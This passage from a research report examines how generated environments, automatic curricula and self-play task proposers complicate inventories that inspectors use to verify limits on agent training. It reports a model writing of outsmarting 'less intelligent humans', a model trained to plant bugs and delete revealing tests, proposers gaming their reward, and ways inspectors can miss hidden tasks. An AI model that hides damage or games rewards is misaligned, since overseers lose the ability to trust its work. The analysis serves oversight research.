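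The comparison is a little unfair to Agent World Model, because TRACE diagnosed the model's failures on τ²-bench itself, while Agent World Model didn't target any benchmark. The gains also carried over less well to other tests. After training for τ²-bench, the model's average score on ToolSandBox, another test of tool use, rose from 0.41 to 0.48 out of 1, but the number of tasks with a perfect score rose only from 19 to 20 out of 129.

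Targeted environments evidently work well on the weakness they address, so developers have a reason to write them late, after seeing the model fail. The diagnosis can also vary between runs. When Kang and colleagues repeated the analysis ten times on the same benchmark, three missing skills appeared every time and a fourth appeared eight times. A developer could guess in advance that a customer-service model would need to practise reading records, but not exactly which environments TRACE would produce.

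### Environments stored before training

The researchers were writing about training, not inspection, so what these methods mean for an inventory is mostly inference. An inventory is easier when a developer generates and stores the environments before training starts, because they exist as files and the developer can list all of them.

Some developers already generate environments on a large scale. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek described a pipeline that created thousands of executable environments for DeepSeek-V3.2, a model it released in late 2025. Alibaba's Tongyi lab described another such pipeline, but used it to produce worked examples instead of rewards for reinforcement learning. Neither company released its pipeline or its environments, so outsiders can't tell how broad the environments were.

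The survey by Li and colleagues reports that Tongyi's AgentScaler drew on 30,000 existing APIs, the functions through which programs use one another's services. The survey also lists NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal as a case where DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the environments, which shows that one company's model can produce training environments for another's.

An inventory could list these environments, but inspectors would struggle to review them. Agent World Model's 1,000 environments contain about two million lines of code. An inspector reading 400 lines an hour would need about 5,000 hours, or more than two working years, before looking at the separate checking programs for 10,000 tasks. The code might have cost the developer less than $1,000. ClawEnvKit's 1,040 environments would take less time to review, but at five minutes each, an inspector would still need about 87 hours, nearly five times as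 long as ClawEnvKit took to write them.

An inspector doesn't always have to read every environment. If a developer has promised to train no agents and declares Agent World Model, the description of the pipeline is enough to show a violation, because the pipeline is designed to produce tasks that need several tool calls. The number of environments matters more when a developer declares 1,000 generated environments as harmless and one of them isn't, because a random sample of 100 would probably miss it.

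Language models could do some of the reading, as they did in the bug review by Wang and colleagues. In the same sample, GPT-5.1 found an average of 4.1 bugs per environment and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 2.7. Hidden agentic tasks may be easier or harder to spot than bugs, and nobody in that study had planted anything for the models to find. Still, the gap between their counts suggests that an inspector shouldn't rely on a single model's review.

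### Environments written during training

A developer can't list an environment that a model hasn't written yet. Whether that makes an inventory incomplete depends partly on what "before training" means. TRACE finishes each environment before it trains the corresponding add-on, but only after the main model has attempted tasks and failed. An inventory due before the project begins therefore can't include these environments. The developer can list them if additions are allowed before each stage of training, but the inspector may then have very little time to look at them.

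EnvHarness, a system from Google and two American universities (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has a language model write wrappers around existing environments instead of writing new ones, so even an inventory's entry for the original environment can be misleading. In one example, a text game set in a house, the agent has to put a clean mug on a desk. A wrapper can hide the mug in a drawer, cut the description of the room to two sentences, or add a second job, such as heating a potato. The language model reviews the agent's attempts, identifies what the agent does badly, writes a wrapper that makes it practise that, and tests the wrapper on new attempts.

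The original game and its grader stay the same, so an inventory that lists the game would still be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the agent now has to search drawers and finish two jobs in a row.

Huang and colleagues produced wrapped environments in batches of 50, each targeting the agent's remaining weaknesses. After 300 environments, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 47.7% to 54.8%, compared with 52.1% after the same number of unmodified environments. The agent improved by collecting written advice from its own attempts, and its weights never changed. The experiment shows that a model can adapt new environments to an agent's progress, but not that this works when reinforcement learning is changing the agent's weights.

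A separate experiment did use reinforcement learning, on a version of Qwen3 with 8 billion weights. Training on wrapped environments gave an average success rate of 88.4% on the household game, compared with 85.5% for training on the originals. On a simulated shopping site, the rates were 67.4% and 66.0%. The gains are small, and the model trained on wrapped environments did slightly worse on the types of household task held out from training.

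The remaining step, in which a model keeps writing environments throughout a reinforcement-learning run, doesn't look expensive. At ClawEnvKit's rate of one environment a minute, a single pipeline could write about 1,400 a day for roughly $110. Wang and colleagues list as future work a version in which the agent in training would help write its own new environments. Models that invent tasks for themselves already exist. If environments were written during the run, an inventory filed at the start could list the prompts, the model that writes the code and the tests the code must pass, but none of the environments.

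## Automatic curricula that choose tasks during training

A developer can also change what a model learns without writing new environments, by changing which tasks it practises and how often. An **automatic curriculum** is a rule that picks or alters tasks during training according to how well the model is doing. RLVE's rule for making problems harder is a simple example. Most other examples come from research on agents that play small games or walk across simulated terrain. In 2026 one group let a language model set the curriculum for its own training.

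### How tasks come to depend on the model

Without a curriculum, a procedural generator draws tasks from the same distribution throughout training. An automatic curriculum changes the distribution as it goes:

xₜ ~ D(θₜ, Hₜ, s)

- xₜ is the task that the model gets at step t of training, and ~ means "is drawn at random from".
- D is the curriculum, a rule that gives each possible task a probability.
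- θₜ stands for the model's weights at step t.
- Hₜ is the history, meaning the tasks so far and how the model scored on them.
- s is the seed. The same rule with the same weights, history and seed always picks the same task.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar definition, in which an "environment policy" takes an agent's current way of choosing actions and returns a distribution over environment settings. The formula above adds the history and the seed because rebuilding the tasks requires them.

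Some curricula, such as RLVE's, choose tasks using only recent scores. But those scores depend on the weights, and the weights at step 1,000 depend on the previous 999 steps. In general, a developer can't work out the 1,000th task without running the training that leads to it. To rebuild that task afterwards, an inspector would need the program, its settings, the seed, the saved scores and sometimes the saved weights.

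### Replaying levels the agent has half learned

*Prioritized Level Replay*, by Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), was an early and influential method. A "level" is one generated stage of a game and corresponds to a task. Before each attempt, the program decides at random whether to give the agent a new level or one it has seen before. After the attempt, the program scores the level by how badly the agent predicted its own reward. The predictions are usually accurate on levels the agent has mastered and on levels where it always fails, so large errors suggest that the agent has partly learned a level. The program replays the levels with the largest errors most often.

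The probability of replaying a particular level is

P = (1 − ρ) × P_score + ρ × P_stale

P_score depends on the level's rank by score, with the highest-scoring level ranked 1. A level of rank r gets a weight of (1/r)^(1/β), divided by the total for all levels. P_stale is included because old scores become unreliable as the agent changes, and it is proportional to the number of attempts since the level last came up. The developer chooses β, which controls how strongly the rule favours high scores, and ρ, which controls how much staleness counts.

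With three levels and β = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so P_score is 55%, 27% and 18%. Jiang and colleagues set both β and ρ to 0.1 for the Procgen games. The weights are then 1, 1/1,024 and 1/59,049, so about nine replays in ten go to the level with the highest score at that moment. The highest-scoring level keeps changing because each attempt updates the level's score.

Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each game and tested them on new ones. Averaged over the games, agents trained with replay scored 28% higher than agents that practised all 200 levels equally. Replay nearly tripled the score on BigFish, didn't change it on Maze, and raised it by a statistically significant amount on 10 of the 16 games.

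In another test, using mazes with blocked doors and hidden keys, replay on 6,000 levels beat uniform sampling from the full set of about four billion. Someone comparing only the number of levels would probably have predicted the opposite.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) presents a later version of level replay that has a theoretical guarantee of robustness. The agent tries new levels only so that the program can score them, and its weights change only after replays. This makes it harder to say which levels the agent "used", because it acts in many levels that it never learns from, though its results there decide what it practises next.

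### Regret and PAIRED

Prediction error is a stand-in for **regret**, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. Regret is hard to measure because the best possible score is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates regret using a second agent.

PAIRED trains three neural networks together. The "protagonist" is the agent that the developer wants to train, the "antagonist" attempts the same mazes, and the "adversary" builds the mazes by placing the start, the goal and then the walls one at a time. The adversary's reward is

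regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

Each agent attempts a maze several times, and in practice the calculation uses the antagonist's best score and the protagonist's average. Suppose an agent earns up to 1 for reaching the goal, with a deduction for taking longer:

| Maze | Antagonist's best | Protagonist's average | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Short detour round a wall | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
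| Long winding route | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Goal walled in on all sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversary gets the most reward for the short detour. It gets none for a maze that is impossible or that both agents find easy. The long route gives less reward than the detour because even the antagonist is slow there. Training therefore pushes the adversary towards the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist learns the detour, its regret there falls and the adversary has to build a harder maze.

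Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with random wall placement and with an adversary trained to lower the protagonist's score. That adversary's objective does not penalize impossible mazes. On a hand-designed labyrinth that none of the agents had seen, the PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials, against 10% for the score-lowering adversary and none for random placement. On another hand-designed maze, the PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none.

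The adversary is a **co-trained generator**, meaning that its weights or settings change during the training run it supplies with environments. It can still only arrange walls on a grid of fixed size, so every maze it builds was possible from the start. Random placement could have produced the same mazes, but would almost never have done so.

### Editing levels in ACCEL and POET

Level replay relies on random generation to produce useful levels, which becomes unlikely when there are many possible levels. ACCEL, introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), edits the useful levels it already has. In the maze experiments, it starts with empty rooms. After the agent trains on a level, ACCEL makes a few random changes, such as adding a wall or moving the goal, and has the agent try the result. If the estimated regret is high,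 the edited level joins the stored collection and may be edited again.

ACCEL relies on the assumption that small edits to a level change regret only slightly. On mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, far larger than the training mazes, ACCEL agents succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 25% for level-replay agents.

The idea of growing levels by editing them came from earlier work on evolution. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), from Uber AI Labs, trained simulated two-legged walkers to cross rough ground. POET keeps a collection of terrains, each with its own neural network controlling a walker. It alters existing terrains, keeps the new ones that seem neither too easy nor too hard, and trains a network on each. It also occasionally tries networks on one another's terrains, and replaces a terrain's network if another does better there.

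These transfers were essential for some of POET's terrains. Networks failed on those terrains when trained on them from scratch, and also when trained on a sequence of terrains that led directly up to them. A network that walks well on one terrain may therefore have trained on several others first, so a list of its training environments would have to trace its weights back through each of them.

ACCEL trains one generalist instead of the many specialists that POET produces. Parker-Holder and colleagues report that ACCEL produced terrains of similar difficulty using less than 0.5% of POET's simulated steps, although its walkers rarely succeeded on the hardest POET terrains.

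Wang and colleagues hoped that such a process could keep inventing challenges indefinitely, but expected it to stop when it ran out of computing power or possible terrains. *Enhanced POET* (2020) explicitly aimed for unbounded invention. Level replay became a standard component, and *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) both still choose stored levels by score and staleness.

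### A language model that adjusts its own training

In all of these methods, a scoring rule or a separate network chooses the tasks. In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) instead had the model in training, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, choose them.

The task is a text puzzle in which the model must move several pieces across a grid to their goals without letting them collide or step into holes. Sometimes one piece has to wait while another passes. For each of eight grid sizes, from 3×3 to 10×10, the model sets the share of puzzles with that size, the proportion of cells that are holes, and the proportion of puzzles that require waiting, for a total of 24 numbers. A procedural generator then makes the puzzles from these settings.

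Training went as follows:

1. The generator produced 4,000 puzzles from randomly chosen settings, and the model trained on them.
2. The model attempted a fixed set of test puzzles. A program counted its failures by grid size and by type, such as collisions, holes and unreadable answers.
3. The model read these counts, some general advice, the earlier settings and results, and a note of how far training had got. It then wrote new settings for the next 4,000 puzzles.
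4. A program adjusted the settings where necessary to keep them within the permitted limits, and the cycle began again. There were three rounds of training in all.

The model trained only on two-piece puzzles, and Chen and colleagues tested it on puzzles with three, four and five pieces. The table gives the percentage of puzzles for which it found a legal solution.

| Who set the training puzzles | 3 pieces | 4 pieces | 5 pieces |
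|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Nobody (one random choice of settings throughout) | 40.4 | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| The original, untrained model | 45.2 | 27.6 | 16.0 |
| The model in training | 51.7 | 33.1 | 18.7 |
| The model in training, also told the details of the training algorithm | 38.8 | 24.8 | 14.2 |

Most of the gain came from training itself, and the choice of settings added between 4 and 11 points. That added gain disappeared when the model received information about the training algorithm, which apparently distracted it from its failures and left the result slightly worse than never changing the settings. The table gives no margins of error. Chen and colleagues say their method beats carefully designed curricula, but the fixed settings in this comparison were random, so a person tuning them by hand might have done better.

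They also report beating much larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Those models attempted the puzzles without special training, so the comparison provides little evidence about the curriculum.

The settings depended heavily on which model wrote them. After the opening round, the untrained model dropped every grid of 7×7 or larger and put all 4,000 puzzles into the four smallest sizes. The partly trained model kept all eight sizes, with 5% of the puzzles on the hardest grids and most of the rest on sizes just within its ability. Changing the weights changed the tasks, which is the dependence that θₜ represents in the formula.

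The wording of the prompt also mattered, because under some versions the model gave larger grids more holes regardless of its failures. To reproduce this curriculum, an inspector would need the prompt, the failure counts and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from each round.

### Selecting tasks and enlarging the space

The Qwen model's choices were limited to what the generator could already produce. Chen and colleagues leave to future work letting the model change the generator itself, for example by adding new game mechanics. For an inventory, the most important difference between curricula is whether they select tasks from a fixed space or enlarge that space.

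When a curriculum only selects tasks, an inventory that describes the whole space stays correct and complete. The entry "Puzzles on grids from 3×3 to 10×10, with up to half the cells as holes" was true in every round of the experiment, even when the untrained model stopped using half of the sizes. An inspector can learn from this entry which tasks were possible, but not which ones the model practised or how often. In the Procgen experiment, even a full list of the 200 levels would have been identical for the agents with and without replay, although their scores differed by 28%.

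When a curriculum adds new tasks, an environment inventory becomes incomplete as soon as the model trains on one that isn't listed. TRACE's new environments, for example, would make a list of the original customer-service tasks incomplete.

Li and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey. Their "difficulty-driven" methods match the complexity of tasks to the agent, while "scaling-driven" ones add more varied scenarios or new structures. The two distinctions aren't identical, since a developer can often add variety without going beyond what an existing generator can produce.

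Whether an edit enlarges the space can depend on how the developer described the space. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) train a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. If the generator always puts the cheese in the top left corner and ACCEL's edits can move it, the edits create mazes that the generator never produces. An inventory that lists the generating program is then incomplete, while one that describes the space as "mazes containing one piece of cheese" is still complete but was less informative to begin with. A developer who wants to avoid filing updates therefore has a reason to choose the vaguer description.

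### Two runs with the same declaration

Suppose two developers declare the same generator, a version of RandomWorld whose tasks need between 1 and 20 tool calls. They start from the same model and each train on a million tasks, but they use different curricula. Developer A makes the tasks longer only when the model solves 90% of them at the current length. Developer B picks the longest tasks that the model completes at least once in 64 attempts. The runs might end up like this:

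| Tool calls per task | Tasks in run A | Tasks in run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 900,000 | 50,000 |
| 4 to 10 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| 11 to 20 | 0 | 800,000 |

The inventories for runs A and B contain the same line, and both are correct and complete. But if tasks are spread evenly within each row, solving them all takes about 2.5 million calls in run A and 13.6 million in run B. Model A has learned to look things up quickly, while model B has had a lot of practice carrying out long sequences of actions, which a tool-only rule would be mainly meant to limit.

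These numbers are invented, but experiments with small agents show the same effect. Parker-Holder and colleagues trained walkers on terrain from a single generator with five parameters. Two of their curricula, level replay and an older method called ALP-GMM, gave almost the same success rate on a mixed obstacle course (21% and 20%), but the walkers had learned different skills. The level-replay walkers crossed pits in 20% of attempts and rough ground in 23%, while the ALP-GMM walkers crossed pits in 58% and rough ground in 13%.

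A curriculum can change which goal an agent learns. In the mouse experiment, the grader always rewards reaching the cheese. When the generator puts the cheese in the corner in 99% of mazes and elsewhere in 1%, a mouse trained on randomly drawn mazes learns to run to the corner and often ignores cheese elsewhere. Running to the corner earns nearly the maximum reward in training, so the rare exceptions do little to change this behavior. Curricula based on regret choose those exceptions more often, because the mouse does badly on them when it could do well. With the same 1% of exceptions, mice trained by level replay or ACCEL learned to go to the cheese.

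Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that these curricula also failed in some cases when the exceptions were even rarer. In a harder game with keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than drawing tasks at random when it had to estimate regret from the agent's own best scores. These experiments all used small grid worlds. Still, the result counts against banning automatic curricula to make inventories more informative, since the curriculum corrected the mouse's goal.

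An inspector couldn't tell the two kinds of mouse apart by reading the grader, which rewards cheese in both cases.

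## Models that propose their own training tasks

The Qwen model that set its own curriculum could only adjust the settings of a program that people had written. A **task proposer** is a model that writes the tasks themselves, for itself or for another model. Researchers call the arrangement self-play when the proposer trains alongside the "solver", the model that attempts its tasks. They borrow the term from game-playing systems such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules.

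### The Absolute Zero Reasoner

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) set out to train a language model without any tasks written by people. Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, uses one model both to propose tasks and to solve them, and the prompt determines which it does.

Every task involves a short Python program, an input, and the output that the program returns for that input. The three types of task differ in what the solver has to work out:

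- In deduction, it sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output, and finds an input that would produce it.
- In induction, it sees some pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program that must also work on pairs it hasn't seen.

One of the programs in the paper sorts a list of numbers, multiplies the smallest by the length of the list, the next by one less, and so on, and adds up the results. Such a program might go through the loop like this:

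1. The prompt shows the model six earlier tasks and asks for a new one that differs from them. (The very first prompt contains a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.)
2. The model writes the sorting program and picks the input [1, 2, 2, 3].
3. A Python executor, which is software that runs Python code, runs the program. It rejects programs that crash, return nothing, or use forbidden modules such as those for random numbers, dates and starting other processes. It also runs the program twice to check that the output stays the same. Here the output is 4×1 + 3×2 + 2×2 + 1×3 = 17.
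4. The task joins a store of past tasks. As a deduction task, it shows the solver the program and the list, and the right answer is 17. As an abduction task, it shows the program and the number 17. The executor would then accept [1, 2, 2, 3] but also [17], since both give the right output.
5. The model attempts the task eight times, and the share of successes determines the proposer's reward.
6. The training algorithm updates the weights using both sets of scores. The same weights do both jobs, so a slightly different model writes the next tasks.

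If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and otherwise r = 1 − s

If two of the eight attempts at the sorting task succeed, the success rate s is 0.25 and the proposer receives 0.75. The proposer's highest reward is 0.875, for a task that the model solves once in eight attempts. A proposal that fails the executor's checks receives −1. As solver, the model receives 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for an unreadable one.

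A full run had 500 rounds with up to 192 proposals in each, or up to 96,000 in total.

### What the Absolute Zero Reasoner learned

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three coding benchmarks and six maths benchmarks written by other people. The table compares one of these models with models that other groups trained on human-selected problems. All of them started from versions of Qwen2.5 with seven billion weights.

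| Model | Human-selected problems | Coding | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder, before training | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same model after Absolute Zero training | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

The self-taught model had the best average, but it led CodeR1 by only 0.3 points on coding, and the models trained on maths problems beat it on maths. Its 15-point improvement in maths is still surprising, since it never trained on maths problems as such. Someone reading an inventory entry such as "puzzles about short Python programs" would not have expected it.

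Larger versions of Qwen2.5 Coder gained more. The models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, improved by only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 points it gained when another group trained it on ordinary maths problems.

The Llama model also produced some worrying reasoning. Zhao and colleagues print one example, from round 132, in which the model was thinking up a new puzzle and wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that self-play still needs oversight.

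This example is weak evidence that self-play makes models hostile. The prompt asked for a program that would challenge a "test subject", as in an IQ test, so a plan to outsmart the solver is close to what the researchers requested. They say they saw several such cases, but they don't give a rate or compare the trained model with the untrained one. As far as the example shows, the model only wrote a puzzle. Still, even a complete list of the proposed tasks would have included the puzzle but not the reasoning behind it.

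### Changing the proposer's reward

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi reran the Absolute Zero code with a different reward for the proposer. Earlier research suggested that a solver learns most from tasks it gets right about half the time, so they used r = 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, which is highest when the solver's success rate s is 0.5.

| Successes in 8 attempts | Original reward | Altered reward |
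|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The two formulas favour quite different tasks, yet the change lowered final accuracy by only 2% and had little effect on how varied the model's output was. Zhao and colleagues had found something similar when they stopped rewarding proposals and trained the model only on solving. The general version of Qwen2.5 then improved from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method.

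Training only the solver still changes the proposer if the same weights do both jobs. Chae and colleagues call their own solver-only experiment a "frozen proposer", which could mislead an inspector. For an inventory, a **frozen generator** is one that doesn't change at all during the training run it supplies.

To see how the proposals changed, Chae and colleagues collected 800 deduction questions from different points in a run and had the trained and untrained models answer each one eight times. Later questions were harder and led to longer answers, especially from the trained model. Zhao and colleagues also found that the proposed programs became more complex and varied during training, although the reward formula includes neither property. An inspector who saw only the first few hundred tasks would therefore underestimate how difficult and varied the later tasks were.

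Chae and colleagues also gave the models many attempts at each benchmark problem. The trained models did better with only a few attempts, but the untrained models did slightly better with hundreds, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. Chae and colleagues argue that self-play makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, without extending its abilities. They tested one system and two small models, so it is unclear whether this holds for leading developers' much larger models.

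### Planting and repairing bugs

The Absolute Zero Reasoner answers each task in a single reply, so its tasks aren't agentic under the working definition. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, applied the same idea to agentic work in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. Their model, which has 32 billion weights, plants bugs in real software projects and then repairs them.

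The researchers supply Docker images, which are packaged copies of a project with everything it needs to run. They don't supply bug reports or even instructions for running the project's tests. In both roles the model works through an editor and Bash, a program that carries out typed commands. If the project were a calendar program, a task might go like this:

1. The model explores the code, finds out how to run the tests, and writes a script that runs them and another that reads the results.
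2. It deletes the code for repeating events and adjusts the rest so that the calendar still runs. (The prompts ask it either to delete code or to undo past changes.)
3. It removes the tests that would reveal the damage.
4. Automatic checks confirm that the chosen tests passed before the deletion, that some of them fail after it, and that every file the model changed contributes to the bug.
5. In its second role, the model receives the damaged project and the tests that it removed, and has to make them pass. The project's history is gone, so the model can't look up the old code. Before scoring the repair, the system restores the original test files.
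6. If a repair fails, the project with the failed repair in it can become a new task. The researchers allow this only once per bug.

The reward for planting a bug is

- −1 if the bug fails the automatic checks
- −0.8 if none of the repair attempts succeed or all of them do
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

The reward for a bug is 0.775 if the model repairs it in one of eight attempts, and 0.1 if the model repairs it in four. For each repair attempt, the model receives a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and −1 if they don't.

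Planting bugs is also an agentic environment, in which the model earns reward for breaking software and hiding the damage. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this ability could be misused to produce vulnerable code. An inventory that listed only the repair tasks would omit the half of the training that an inspector would arguably most want to know about.

The model improved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, where Wei and colleagues estimate the noise at around 2 points, and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 software problems. It also stayed ahead of a model trained on the same projects with human-written bug reports and tests. The run used 512 GPUs, far more than most experiments on generated environments.

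They also ran the method with parts missing:

- A model that only repaired bugs, using a fixed collection from earlier self-play runs, did worse than one that planted new bugs throughout.
- Ignoring the repair rate, and rewarding any bug that passed the checks, made almost no difference.
- When the prompt simply asked for bugs, without suggesting how to create them, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes and learned less from repairing them.

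### Later systems

Self-play for agents spread quickly in 2026. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often the bug-planting loop produces bugs the solver can learn from. A solver attempted each of 63 planted bugs four times. It failed every attempt on 47 and succeeded every time on 3, which left 13 with the mixed results that reinforcement learning needs.

Their remedy is a "teacher", a stronger model with fixed weights. If the solver always fails to fix a bug but the teacher succeeds at least half the time, the solver studies the teacher's repairs as worked examples. If the solver has mixed results on a bug and the teacher does better, the solver practises on it by reinforcement learning. The bug-planting model, which here has its own weights, earns a reward for each bug that falls into either group.

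Liang and colleagues started from 101 real software issues and a version of Qwen3 Coder with 30 billion weights. They built their own version of Self-play SWE-RL for comparison. None of the training tasks came from TerminalBench 2.1, which tests agents on jobs in a computer terminal.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 11.0 |
| Self-play SWE-RL | 29.1 | 13.1 |
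| Self-play SWE-RL with a teacher | 29.9 | 14.7 |
| SWE-growth | 31.7 | 17.2 |
| The teacher itself | 38.5 | 42.1 |

(Scores are percentages.)

The scores vary by one or two points between repeated tests, so some of the smaller differences could be noise. Self-play SWE-RL gained much less here than Wei and colleagues reported, perhaps because Liang and colleagues used a different model and their own version of the method.

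*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) extended self-play beyond code. One of its test beds is AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with made-up users. The proposer first explores the apps, then announces a task and carries it out, which shows that the task is possible. It saves the state of the apps at the end and at useful points along the way. The solver gets full marks for reaching the same end state and partial marks for reaching some of the saved points. For example, if the proposer found an invitation in an inbox and added it to a calendar, the saved calendar entry would be the check.

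After this training, an agent with 30 billion weights completed 59.7% of AppWorld's test tasks, compared with 62.7% for one trained on tasks that people wrote. According to Liu and colleagues, AppWorld's creators took five months to produce their data, so a developer might well accept a loss of three points to avoid that work. A rival method whose proposer is a fixed model reached about 52%. The two methods differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that keeping the proposer fixed may lower the agent's score.

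### What stays fixed and what changes

*Survive or Collapse* (2026) formally describes self-play on code by separating the parts that stay fixed from those that change. The fixed parts are the executor, the prompt templates and the "data gate", a rule that determines which proposals enter the training pool. The proposer, the solver and the pool of tasks change. The systems above can be divided the same way, although the fixed parts do less in some than in others.

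| Part | Absolute Zero | Self-play SWE-RL | Explorer-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface (fixed) | One written reply | Bash and an editor | The actions of a simulated world |
| Starting material (fixed) | One trivial program | Docker images of real projects | Starting states of the simulated world |
| Proposer's reward (fixed) | Highest when the solver rarely succeeds | Highest when the solver rarely succeeds | Highest when it succeeds half the time, plus bonuses for subtasks and variety |
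| Source of the right answer | Running the proposed program | The project's tests, run by a script that the model wrote | The end state that the proposer reached |
| Tasks | Change | Change | Change |
| Proposer's weights | Change | Change | Change |

In Absolute Zero, the executor alone determines the right answer. In Self-play SWE-RL, the model writes the script that runs the tests and the program that reads the results, so part of the grader differs for every task. The fixed checks establish only that these scripts work.

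Other groups have kept fewer parts of the training loop fixed. Some still use a Python executor or a proof checker, as *CompassPlay* (2026) does, but those can't score a written report. In *SCOPE* (2026), a frozen copy of the starting model uses a source document to write the scoring criteria for each task. It also screens the proposals, because without screening the proposer drifted towards generic tasks that were unrelated to the document but still earned reward. *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026) trains the judge along with the proposer and the solver, so the judge also changes during the run.

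Proposers have also become less constrained. According to *SearchMaster* (2026), an early system for training web-search agents picked each answer from a fixed set and had the proposer write a question that led to it, while a later one let the proposer search freely and write any question. An inventory could have included the fixed set of answers, but the later system has no such set. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model might eventually learn the step that turns its proposals into tasks, which Absolute Zero keeps fixed.

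### Why the tasks can't be listed before the run

As with automatic curricula, the tasks depend on the model's weights, so a developer has to run the training to find out what they are. In Absolute Zero, the tasks also depend on earlier tasks, because each prompt for a deduction or abduction task contains six drawn at random from a store that the run fills.

A developer could ask the starting model for a few thousand proposals before training and give those to an inspector. They would probably resemble the tasks proposed early in training, which Chae and colleagues found to be easier than the later ones. A procedural generator is easier to sample in advance because the developer can set it to its hardest level before training, whereas a model that proposes tasks reaches its hardest level only through training.

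A developer could get a list of tasks before the final training run by doing the run twice. The developer would save every task from the first run, declare them, and then train a fresh copy of the starting model on them. The repair-only experiment by Wei and colleagues was close to this, and the model did worse than with live self-play. They attributed this to the tasks no longer adapting to the model. But the repair-only model also got no practice planting bugs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from using a fixed list. The first run would also leave the developer with another model, trained on undeclared tasks and probably better than the one trained on the declared list.

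### The same loop with a computer terminal

A developer could instead declare only the fixed parts of the loop. Suppose one developer declares the Absolute Zero loop. Another declares the same loop, with the same reward formula and eight attempts per task, but replaces the Python executor with a full computer terminal, where the model can run any command, including ones that install software. The terminal version is hypothetical, though Self-play SWE-RL is already close to it.

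For each terminal task, the proposer writes a script that sets up the starting state, an instruction, and a script that checks for success. It might write a script that breaks a web server's settings, the instruction "get the server running again", and a script that checks whether a page loads. The next task might be to sort a folder of invoices, break into another machine on a simulated network, or train a small neural network. The system would handle all of these in the same way because each has the same three parts.

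To use Absolute Zero's method for terminal tasks, a developer would have to loosen the two checks that kept its tasks simple. The executor forbids programs that start other processes, but starting other processes is most of what people use a terminal for. It also requires identical output from two runs, which would rule out many ordinary jobs, such as those that write the time to a log file.

Wei and colleagues point out that such a free proposer can also earn a high reward without teaching the solver anything. It could write a test that passes at random about a fifth of the time, whatever the solver does. The solver can't improve at this, so the success rate stays where the proposer's reward is highest. Requiring the test to give the same result every time doesn't help much, because the test can compute its "random" number from the text of the solver's code. Even a proposer with less freedom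 can settle on one narrow kind of task, such as ever longer multiplications. Wei and colleagues present these strategies as theoretical and doubt that a proposer with no awareness of its own situation would find them. They advise keeping the proposer working from real code and stopping before it drifts far from its original instructions.

So one terminal run could consist mostly of server repairs, another with the same fixed parts could consist mostly of break-ins, and a third might teach the model nothing.

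An inspector could learn a good deal about the Python version from a list of its fixed parts, because every task the proposer invents is a question about a short program, and the solver answers it in one reply. The inspector could test this by submitting other kinds of task and seeing whether the executor rejects them.

For the terminal version, how useful the list is depends on the rule. If an agreement bans every agentic environment, an inspector can identify a violation from the interface alone. If the agreement allows narrow agents, as Aguirre's proposal does, the inspector also needs to know how broad the training was, which the fixed parts don't show.

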